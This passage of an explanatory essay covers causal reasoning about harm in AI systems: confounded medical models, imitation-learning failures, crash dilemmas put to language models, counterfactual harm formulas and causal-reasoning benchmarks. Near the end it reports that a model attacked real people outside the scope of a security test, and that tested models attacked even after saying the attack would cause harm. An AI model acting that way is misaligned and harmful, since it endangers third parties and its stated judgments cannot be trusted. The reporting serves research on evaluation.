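The rule was true of the records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

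The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. So the researchers kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial and used logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma directly.

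Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer method to one of the original datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. Their model adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can see what each contributes. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest, where it was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause for these. A test on past patients can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

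The asthma score is easy to edit in such a model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for doing this, and its example sets the risk for patients with asthma to average. An edit like this is likely to lower a model's measured accuracy on past patients, because those with asthma did do better than average.

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue that changing the weight does not address the main problem. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had said they assumed these two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but the probabilities differed for patients with asthma.

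This criticism seems right. Setting the risk to average is safer than leaving it low, but it is still a guess about patients the hospitals rarely sent home. Recording the treatment would not have been enough either, because adjustment needs examples of each action in each group. In the crash log, the death rate for braking in severe emergencies comes from just 40 cases, and without them nobody could have calculated the 12 per cent.

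### Copying the brake light

A system can also learn to act without predicting outcomes. *When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) contrasts reinforcement learning with imitation learning, which trains a driving system to copy an expert's behaviour. An imitator doesn't need a numerical penalty for death, because it relies on the expert having avoided deaths, but it must still respond to the same things as the expert.

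de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe how this can fail. Imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings the light is an excellent guide to whether the driver is braking, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. But when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. The second network has only the road to go on and drives well.

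The researchers tested this on five simple tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. Some networks could see the expert's previous action, and others could not. Both groups learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others did but played worse.

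De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average). Collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

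De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to experiment. They trained a network that could use any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and favoured the subsets that earned the most reward. On the two simplest tasks, this method found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. They also tried asking the expert what to do in selected situations, which worked on those two tasks but not on the Atari games. They acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in simple settings. On a real road, every attempt with the wrong inputs could cause a crash.

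Later researchers have mostly dealt with one version of the problem at a time. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses systems that learn to repeat their previous action, with a method that needs no trial runs during training. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a related failure in which a driving system that is given its own speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. They conclude that each version has needed its own fix or expensive further help from an expert, and that the problem remains unsolved.

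They ran into a version of this problem while training a small network to correct a robot's main model, using the moments when a human operator took over. If the small network received the main model's intended action as an input, it could learn to cancel that action, and would then have to learn the whole task from a few corrections. They removed the input, and two hours of human data then raised the robot's success at plugging a connector into a socket from 10 to 53 per cent.

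Guo and colleagues mention researchers who don't accept the causal diagnosis and instead blame distribution shift, in which the system's own mistakes lead it into situations the expert never faced. Both explanations can be true of the brake light. The network relied on the wrong signal from the start, but this became a problem only when its own actions, rather than the expert's, controlled the light.

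### When a correlation is good enough

Defenders of correlational methods can reply that these failures come from using a prediction for the wrong purpose or leaving out a relevant factor. An ambulance dispatcher who hears that a driver swerved should expect a death in 16.5 per cent of such cases. The raw rate is right for this purpose because the dispatcher isn't choosing what the driver does. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) makes a similar point about the pneumonia model. The model works well for health insurers, who need to know what happens under usual care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

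Correlations can also be enough to choose correctly. The adjusted rates of 12 and 6 per cent came entirely from the log. They are right if severity is the only confounder, if the log records it accurately, and if future emergencies are like past ones. A model that learned to predict deaths from both the action and the severity would rank swerving first, even without information about which variables were causes. De Haan and colleagues accept that relying on correlates does no harm when conditions are the same in training and use.

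Removing every non-causal cue also has a drawback. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, as well as what it shows. They warn that removing such information from medical models could make them much less accurate.

The reply is correct, but no one can tell from the records alone whether its conditions hold. Perhaps skilled drivers swerve more often and would have had fewer deaths whatever they did. The log would then make swerving look safer than it is for an average driver.

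Swerving would still be the better choice if severe emergencies became twice as common, because it is safer at both levels of severity. But ice could reverse the ranking by making cars that swerve lose control. A system can also change conditions by acting on its own predictions, as a hospital would if it began sending patients with asthma home. Assuming that conditions will stay the same is therefore safer for an insurer making forecasts than for a machine that takes over decisions from the people in its records.

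### Choosing who dies

Even with perfect predictions, a system would need to decide how bad each outcome is. Much of the debate about self-driving cars concerns an extreme case, in which the car must choose who dies. Researchers now put such dilemmas to language models. Many come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces a typical example. A car's brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a barrier, it will kill its passengers, a woman and an elderly couple.

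In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the victims' ages, their number and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto measured how much each factor changed a model's choices and compared the results with the human average. The distance from that average shrank by about 21 per cent for each tenfold increase in model size. This comparison measures agreement with the human participants, most of them from Western countries, and doesn't show that the choices are right.

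A model's answers may not reflect a stable preference. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves five people but kills one. GPT-4o said yes 14 per cent of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99 per cent of the time when asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had said yes to the first question 30 per cent of the time. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, kept answering yes even after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no. These models are no longer current, but the results show why testing one wording on one day is not enough to establish a model's preference. Models may also decline to choose. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports frequent refusals in early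 tests on crash dilemmas and attributes them to safety mechanisms.

Experiments like Takemoto's vary the victims systematically, so they show how a victim's age, for example, causally affects a model's answer. They don't show whether the model can foresee the consequences of an action, because the dilemmas state who will die under each option. In the brake-or-swerve example, a system could value lives exactly as most people do and still choose the action that kills twice as many.

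Some researchers want to train vehicles to make these choices. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a component that learns from human feedback, with one version that minimises casualties and another that rules out treating people merely as means. Its evaluation uses 200 collision scenarios annotated by people. Geisslinger and colleagues instead favour treating dilemmas as a limiting case of managing risk, and their planner ignores age, gender and other personal characteristics. It still needs a measure of harm, and it uses the expected severity of an injury without comparing that to what would have happened to the person otherwise.

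## What would a system have to represent to take account of harm and death?

Four abilities can be mistaken for an understanding of death. A system may have a label for death, such as a column in a crash log. It may model how injuries happen. It may assign a value to death, and it may use that value to choose its actions. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. The pneumonia networks had the label and predicted it well without representing the care that kept patients with asthma alive. Kraus and colleagues assigned a value to death, but used it only to judge liability, not to control a car. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has no label for death, because it steers according to the risk of serious injury and does not treat death separately.

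A system therefore needs more than a label for death to protect anyone, and it can offer some protection without one. A harder question is whether it should assign the value to every injury, as the planner does, or only to injuries that people would otherwise have escaped. Most people think the difference matters, and would judge a doctor who poisons a patient differently from one who fails to save a patient, even though both patients die.

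### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, so the survival rate is 80 per cent with either treatment.

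| Of every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

The second row shows expected harm. Treatment 1 never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 does this to 10 patients in 100, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors favour treatment 1 for this reason. A system that measured only survival would have no basis for choosing between the two.

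The survival rates do not reveal these figures. Suppose a large trial shows only that 50 per cent of patients live without a treatment and 80 per cent live with it. Any patient whom the treatment harmed must be among the 20 per cent who died, so the harm can't exceed 0.2. It could also be 0, if those patients would all have died anyway. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the general limits. If p is the survival rate with treatment and q the rate without it, then:

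max(0, q − p) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(1 − p, q)

For both treatments this gives a range from 0 to 0.2, and a bigger trial would not narrow it. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the further assumption that the drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not. Its harm would be 0 if it killed only patients who would have died of the disease, and 0.2 if it killed only patients who would have lived. A pharmacologist who knew how the drug kills might be able to tell which of these figures is closest to the truth.

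### Putting harm into the objective

Richens and colleagues start from the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To make this precise they replace "without it" with a chosen default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm that action a did to someone in circumstances x, given that outcome y followed, is:

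h(a, x, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is the default action, y* ranges over the outcomes that might have followed it, and U is the person's utility. For each y*, the formula calculates how much better y* would have been than the actual outcome, and weights the difference by how likely y* was, given everything that actually happened. The "max" sets the difference to zero where y* would have been no better.

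If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm to a patient who died after treatment 2 is 0.5, because she had an even chance of living without it. Since 20 per cent of patients given treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The harm to a patient who died after treatment 1 is 0, because the drug had no effect on her and she would have died without it.

Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that the two always add up to the ordinary comparison:

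expected utility of a − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

Both treatments raise survival by 0.3. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Expected utility depends only on the total, so a system that maximises it has no reason to prefer treatment 1, even though treatment 2 kills one patient who would have lived for each extra patient it saves.

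To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh

The number λ, called harm aversion, sets how much extra weight a harm carries. The expected score is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so the system prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is above zero. The penalty can also lead to more deaths. If an improved treatment 2 cured 86 per cent of patients and killed 14 per cent, half of whom would otherwise have lived, its score with λ = 1 would be 0.86 − 0.07 = 0.79. The system would still prefer treatment 1, under which six more patients in every 100 die.

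A vehicle planner could use the same penalty. In the earlier example, braking carried a risk of 0.06 to a pedestrian and swerving a risk of 0.04 to a cyclist, so minimising total risk favoured swerving. But the pedestrian is already in the car's path, and braking can only improve her chances, whereas swerving endangers a cyclist whom the car would otherwise have passed safely. If the default is to carry straight on, and the planner adds up harm person by person, braking scores 0.06 and swerving scores 0.04 + 0.04λ, so the planner brakes when λ is above 0.5.

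Another of their examples shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels an investment that was likely to be profitable. A harm-averse assistant never lowers the expected return. It counts only the losses that its own action adds, and the $10 trade adds none.

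Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model that predicts how far a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, reduces a patient's symptoms. The model's data came from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. They measured harm against a dose of zero, so a patient counts as harmed if her symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Compared with 19.3 milligrams, a somewhat lower dose had 0.2 per cent less average effect and half the expected harm, and a still lower dose had 2 per cent less average effect and 90 per cent less expected harm.

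The trials did not measure that harm directly, because no patient took two doses at the same moment. The figures therefore depend on the model's equation, which assumes that the random part of a patient's response would have been the same at any dose. The steep trade-off is a good reason to look at lower doses, but the 90 per cent figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

### When the causes of death change

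A developer could train the system to avoid treatment 2 without using counterfactuals, for example by giving a larger penalty to deaths that follow it, but this works only while treatment 2 is the one that kills. Suppose the manufacturer removes the poison from treatment 2, so that it behaves as treatment 1 used to, while a contaminant makes treatment 1 behave as treatment 2 did. Survival is still 80 per cent under each. The system has the same figures and the same penalty, so it keeps prescribing treatment 1, which now kills patients who would have lived. Retraining doesn't help, because the new records look just like the old ones.

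Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that followed. Accuracy, cost, reward and ordinary expected utility are all factual. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem covers a choice between the default and at least two other actions, where the person cares enough about outcomes that the best result of any one action beats the worst result of any other. For every factual objective, there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which some policy that maximises the objective chooses strictly harmful actions. Policies that maximise the penalised objective never choose strictly harmful actions, whatever the change, as long as λ is above zero.

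Their example of such a change uses the drug model. A system that penalises variance picks lower doses, which happen to be less harmful, so it looks safe. But if outcomes for untreated patients begin to vary widely, and the variation shrinks as the dose rises, the same system picks a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average effect.

The theorem establishes that a harmful change exists for every factual objective, but not how often such changes occur. The formula for the penalised objective also assumes the true causal model, even after the change, which a real system would not be given. A hospital that had only the survival records could not tell that the contaminant had made treatment 1 the lethal one, and a system with an out-of-date causal model would keep prescribing it even with the harm penalty switched on. The result therefore identifies the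 information that a robustly harm-averse system needs, but not where the system would get it.

### Compared with what?

Applying the formula requires choosing a default action, and that choice can determine whether the actual action counts as a harm, a benefit or neither. In the earlier wet-road example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second could not stop in time for a pedestrian and hit her at about 2.8 metres per second. It would have stopped in time from 11, so if 11 is the default speed, choosing 12 harmed her. If the default is 12, choosing 12 did no harm, because the actual and default actions are the same. If the default is 14, the usual speed on dry days, choosing 12 counts as a benefit to her, because at 14 the car would have hit her at about 8.2 metres per second.

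Richens and colleagues choose the default according to the purpose of the question. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo to measure its effect, and comparing a doctor's actions with standard practice to judge negligence. Choosing the default this way also addresses a familiar puzzle about omissions. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she has hardly harmed him, because nobody expects such a gift. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

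Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a default action can then never do harm. A doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original complaint. The doctor plainly harmed her, if by accident, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula returns zero. Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead, meaning how well off the person should have been. On their definition an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

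- the outcome is worse for her than the default level;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They speak of strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

In the technical sense used here, an action caused an outcome if changing the action would change the outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed as they actually were. The main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The collision is 8 seconds away, and the car's owner, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary vehicle and injured him much more severely.

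Under Richens and colleagues' basic formula, the swerve benefited Bob and did not harm him if the default action is to do nothing. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, it did harm him if his default is to be uninjured. If we hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary vehicle and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury. It was not strict harm, because he would actually have fared worse without the swerve. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him and that he could have steered around the obstacle. If alerting him is added to the list of options, and he is right about his driving, the swerve becomes strict harm. The argument is then about which options the manufacturer should have given the car, which the definition does not settle.

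Holding facts fixed also helps when a second threat would have caused the same harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so on a simple comparison of outcomes the drone did them no harm, which seems absurd. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second version of their formula, which counts only effects along chosen causal paths. Here it would leave out the path by which the bombing kept the rebels from killing the refugees. Beckers and colleagues reply that nobody has said how to choose the paths, so whoever builds the model has too much freedom to get the answer they want.

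The causal structure alone may not settle whether an action harmed someone. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes $1 from a man, and so prevents another thief from taking $2, with a bystander who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The same causal model describes both cases, yet people tend to say that the thief harmed his victim and the bystander did not harm the captive.

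Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition finds harm in some harmless actions and is computationally intractable except in small models with few possible values, which rules out their drug doses. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable, but they expect disputes about harm to involve few variables. They also decline to give a rule for setting the default level. They suggest that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. When an AI system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies, her family may compare the outcome with that of a patient whom a human radiologist would have saved, while the hospital may compare it with what its policy of using the system could achieve.

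The two accounts seem suited to different jobs. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a planner the number it needs for each option to rank them in advance. Beckers and colleagues' qualitative definition is more useful after a crash, when the parties want to know exactly what they disagree about. On either account, people have to decide what a road user is entitled to expect from a car, because no amount of driving data can settle that question.

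### Should a decision rest on what nobody can observe?

Dawid and Senn reject the whole approach as "dangerously misguided" and warn that it will do real harm if doctors use it. One of their main objections is philosophical: a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody ever sees both outcomes, and unless the world is fully deterministic, it is arguable whether the unseen outcome exists. The other is ethical. They argue that doctors maximise the number of recoveries by giving each patient the treatment with the higher chance of recovery, so any method that departs from this rule must lead to fewer recoveries.

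A case from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl illustrates the point. In a trial, 49 per cent of men recovered with a drug and 21 per cent recovered without it. Among men who chose for themselves whether to take it, 70 of every 100 took the drug, and 49 of those 70 recovered. The other 30 declined it, and 21 of them recovered.

Together, the two sources show how many men the drug saves and how many it harms, which neither shows alone. When everyone takes the drug, 49 men in 100 recover, and all 49 are men who would have chosen it. So the men who would decline the drug never recover if they take it. When nobody takes it, 21 in 100 recover, and all 21 are men who would have declined it. So the men who would choose the drug never recover without it. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and harms 21. A doctor who weighted harm three times as heavily as benefit would compare a benefit of 49 with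 a harm of 63 and withhold the drug from everyone. As a result, 21 men in 100 would recover instead of 49.

Dawid and Senn add that the men's own preferences predict what will work, a useful finding that the counterfactual calculation misses. A doctor who asked each man what he wanted and did it would see 70 in 100 recover. Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone could trust the calculation in practice, since it requires the men in the trial and the men in the records to be alike in what they would choose and how they would respond.

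The most recent reply, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026), begins with an example from two other critics, Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. In a game of Russian roulette, a decision-maker chooses between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death, using a counterfactual utility that values a life saved by choosing the safer gamble at half as much as a life saved by choosing the riskier one. If the two gambles are independent, the safer one saves someone whom the riskier would have killed with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, which counts for 1/14 after halving. The riskier one saves someone whom the safer would have killed with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Since 5/42 is more than 1/14, following this rule means choosing the gamble that is more likely to kill.

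Koch and colleagues answer that the mistake is using those weights for that game. They apply the same numbers to a bail hearing. Suppose 1/6 of defendants are rearrested if a judge releases them, and 1/7 if the judge demands cash bail. On the same independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 per cent of defendants and causes one for about 12 per cent. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the rearrests caused by the state's own action, and so prefer release.

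Koch and colleagues' main result is a proof that counterfactual preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if they rank complete descriptions of a case, including what would have happened under each alternative. These axioms are the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and they require, among other things, that preferences never be circular. Critics had argued that counterfactual preferences break the axioms, and Koch and colleagues concede that violations can appear when one looks only at the outcomes that actually occur.

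This answers the charge of incoherence, but a coherent preference can still be a bad one. Dawid and Senn's ethical argument assumes that only the number of recoveries matters. A harm-averse doctor rejects that assumption and accepts fewer recoveries on principle. The loss can be very large, 28 men in every 100 in their example, and anyone who sets λ for a medical system or a car ought to say how many lives they are prepared to lose.

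The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Koch and colleagues report that data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for each potential outcome. The harm penalty isn't additive because it applies to a combination of outcomes, dying if treated and living if not. Trial results for treated and untreated patients don't show how often that combination occurs, which is why, given the survival rates, the harm of treatment 2 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

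Assumptions can close the gap, though some are easier to check than others. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that require an expert to choose from a shortlist of possible answers. Shortlists raise average accuracy, but they can harm an expert who would have been right alone, such as by leaving out the correct answer. If an expert who picks the right answer from a list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it, the harm is the share of cases in which the unaided expert is right and the list omits the answer. No experiment can verify that assumption case by case. Experiments can test the weaker assumption that such shortening does not lower the success rate on average, but this assumption gives only a range for the harm.

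Suppose an expert working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the shortlist would omit the answer in 5 of those 80. It would contain the answer in 15 of the 20 she gets wrong. The harm is 5 per cent under the stronger assumption and between 5 and 20 per cent under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues can estimate these figures from the expert's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system, and they built a method that keeps the average harm below a limit the user sets. In data from two studies with human participants, they found that the most accurate shortlists were not the least harmful.

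Dawid and Senn allow an exception for deterministic mechanisms that people completely understand, where background knowledge can reveal both outcomes in advance. Part of a road accident comes close to this. Given the speed, grip and distance, a physical calculation can show fairly reliably whether the car would have stopped. It is a much weaker guide to whether a pedestrian would have jumped back had the car sounded its horn, or whether a particular person would have survived a slower impact. A system could therefore have good grounds for a counterfactual about the collision but weak grounds for one about the death.

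### Stating a harm and acting on it

In a planner, a harm penalty affects the choice because the program's last step is to compare the penalised scores. A language model acting as an agent has no such visible step, so its statements about harm may not show what will govern its actions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. That October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, for which they replayed the incident in simulation with growing evidence that the target was a real person. As the evidence grew, the model said more often, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models they tested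 frequently attacked in situations where the models had said that attacking would cause harm.

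## Do language models reason about causes or repeat patterns in causal text?

Current language models do more than repeat causal text. When a question describes the relevant causes, they can often compute the answer, even for invented events that they can't have read about. They are less reliable at finding causes by experiment and at recognising when the data are insufficient to answer a causal question. Scores on the best-known test of causal reasoning are weak evidence either way, because a program with no knowledge of causes gets 87 per cent of the test's questions right.

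### Recalling a cause and working one out

In 2023, two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions about the language models of the time. Matej Zečević and colleagues called them "causal parrots", which may talk about causes but are not themselves causal. On this view, a model that says smoking causes cancer is repeating something that people discovered and wrote down. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more hopeful after finding that GPT models beat earlier methods at questions about what would have happened otherwise. Zhao, Yan and Hu point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) that such results came from simple tests, in which each question gave one premise and asked what would have happened had it been false. Real cases often involve several interacting causes and factors that nobody observed.

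The two groups were partly talking about different abilities, both of which are needed to reason about accidents. A model can recall from its training text that wet roads lengthen stopping distances, but it has to work out whether a particular car would have stopped at a lower speed.

Training text can also distort what a model recalls. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT models tested in 2023 often reported causal links where there were none. One possible reason is that writers mark causal links with words such as "therefore" but seldom mention that two events are unconnected. Some Qwen models make the opposite mistake and answer that there is too little information when the text contains enough.

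### How CLadder makes its questions

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that writes questions to test whether models can work out causal answers. It picks a small causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types, spread over Pearl's three levels. It turns these into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and calculates the correct answer from the graph and the numbers. Some stories involve familiar causes, while others use nonsense words or causes that contradict common sense, so that recalled facts don't help. Testers can generate new questions, which makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the answers.

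In one nonsense story, zuph affects wibl and uvzi, and wibl affects uvzi. The probability of zuph is 52 per cent. Uvzi occurs in 58 per cent of cases with zuph and in 23 per cent of cases without it. Is uvzi more likely than not? The calculation is:

0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.412

The answer is therefore no, but CLadder's answer key lists yes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, cite this as one of the dataset's errors. Of 50 CLadder questions they sampled at random, five were ambiguous, two left out necessary information and one had a wrong answer. If that sample is typical, even a perfect reasoner's answers would sometimes differ from the key.

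Models have improved greatly on CLadder. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to a series of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4 got 71.0 per cent, where guessing would get 50. GPT-5.5 got 94.7 per cent when it could reason before answering. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90 per cent with reasoning, which added 9 to 15 points to the three models' scores. On the original CLadder questions, GPT-5.5 did as well with nonsense words and with causes that contradict common sense as with familiar stories, so it can't have been relying on remembered facts.

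### A simple classifier scores 87 per cent

A model could still have learned patterns in the questions themselves. To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, not the causal graph. These features included the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase", "not" and "or". The classifier correctly answered 87 per cent of the questions it had not been trained on.

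The forest does well because CLadder's questions are generated by a program and follow regular patterns. Many questions about a treatment give the chance of an outcome without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment will increase or decrease that chance. Comparing the first two numbers and checking which of the two words the question uses is nearly always enough to answer correctly. Another question type concerns collider bias, a misleading correlation between two independent causes that appears when someone looks only at cases with a particular shared effect. For these questions, the answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no and the answer to "does X not affect Y?" is always yes, whatever the numbers.

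Clarke and colleagues think language models probably picked up these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The dataset is public and has spread widely. Four open models that had probably not seen it scored between 52 and 64 per cent. All four passed 80 per cent after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94 per cent after 16,000. The four models improved at about the same rate, even though the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. One might expect this if they were learning something superficial.

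The researchers also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although a question may have no definite answer without them. Removing the first probability, the second or all of them made the answer impossible to calculate, yet the models' accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording sometimes had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but was almost always wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8 per cent of the time.

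These results show that a high score on CLadder is not enough to establish causal reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack it. Comparing two probabilities is the correct method when nothing confounds the treatment, as in a randomised trial. Dai and colleagues generated their own random questions about interventions and counterfactuals and found that 57.9 per cent could be solved correctly from a lower level of Pearl's ladder. Deleting the causal graph from such questions would not lower the score of a model that could use it.

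The results of deleting the numbers are also hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues expected scores to fall to 50 per cent, but a person guessing whether smoking raises the risk of cancer would do better than that without any numbers. A model that guesses sensibly when the numbers are missing may still use them when they are there. The wording test seems to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning, although reasoning raises the model's score on that type of question from 75 to 99 per cent.

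The results by question type are evidence against the models using the same shortcuts as the forest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with reasoning switched on for the language models.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Collider bias | 100 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactuals | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

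Collider questions have the easiest shortcut, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do best on them. Two of the three language models did far worse on these questions than the forest. Deterministic counterfactual questions are about what would have happened when every event follows with certainty from its causes. The forest did no better than chance on these, while the language models were right about nine times in ten. The language models may have learned subtler patterns, but the forest's 87 per cent is not evidence that they did.

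### Do the models fail on CounterBench?

If models had learned to reason on CLadder's questions, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, provides 1,200 such questions, and the answer to exactly half of them is yes. A typical question describes a chain of five to nine invented events, in which Blaf causes Ziklo, Ziklo causes Trune and so on, and asks whether the last event would have occurred without the first.

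Clarke and colleagues tested seven OpenAI models on CounterBench, running two of them both with and without reasoning. All scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, no better than guessing, while a random forest scored 79.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalise.

The prompt may explain the low scores. The paper calls it a "one-word prompt", which presumably means it told the models to answer only yes or no. Other researchers got much better results from some of the same models.

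| Model and test | Clarke and colleagues | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on CounterBench | 52.2 | 75.8 (Chen and colleagues) |
| Olmo 3 7B on CounterBench | 50.4 | 58.2 (Dai and colleagues) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B on CounterBench | 50.4 | 68.3 (Dai and colleagues) |
| Olmo 3 7B on CLadder | 55.3 | 74.2 (Dai and colleagues) |
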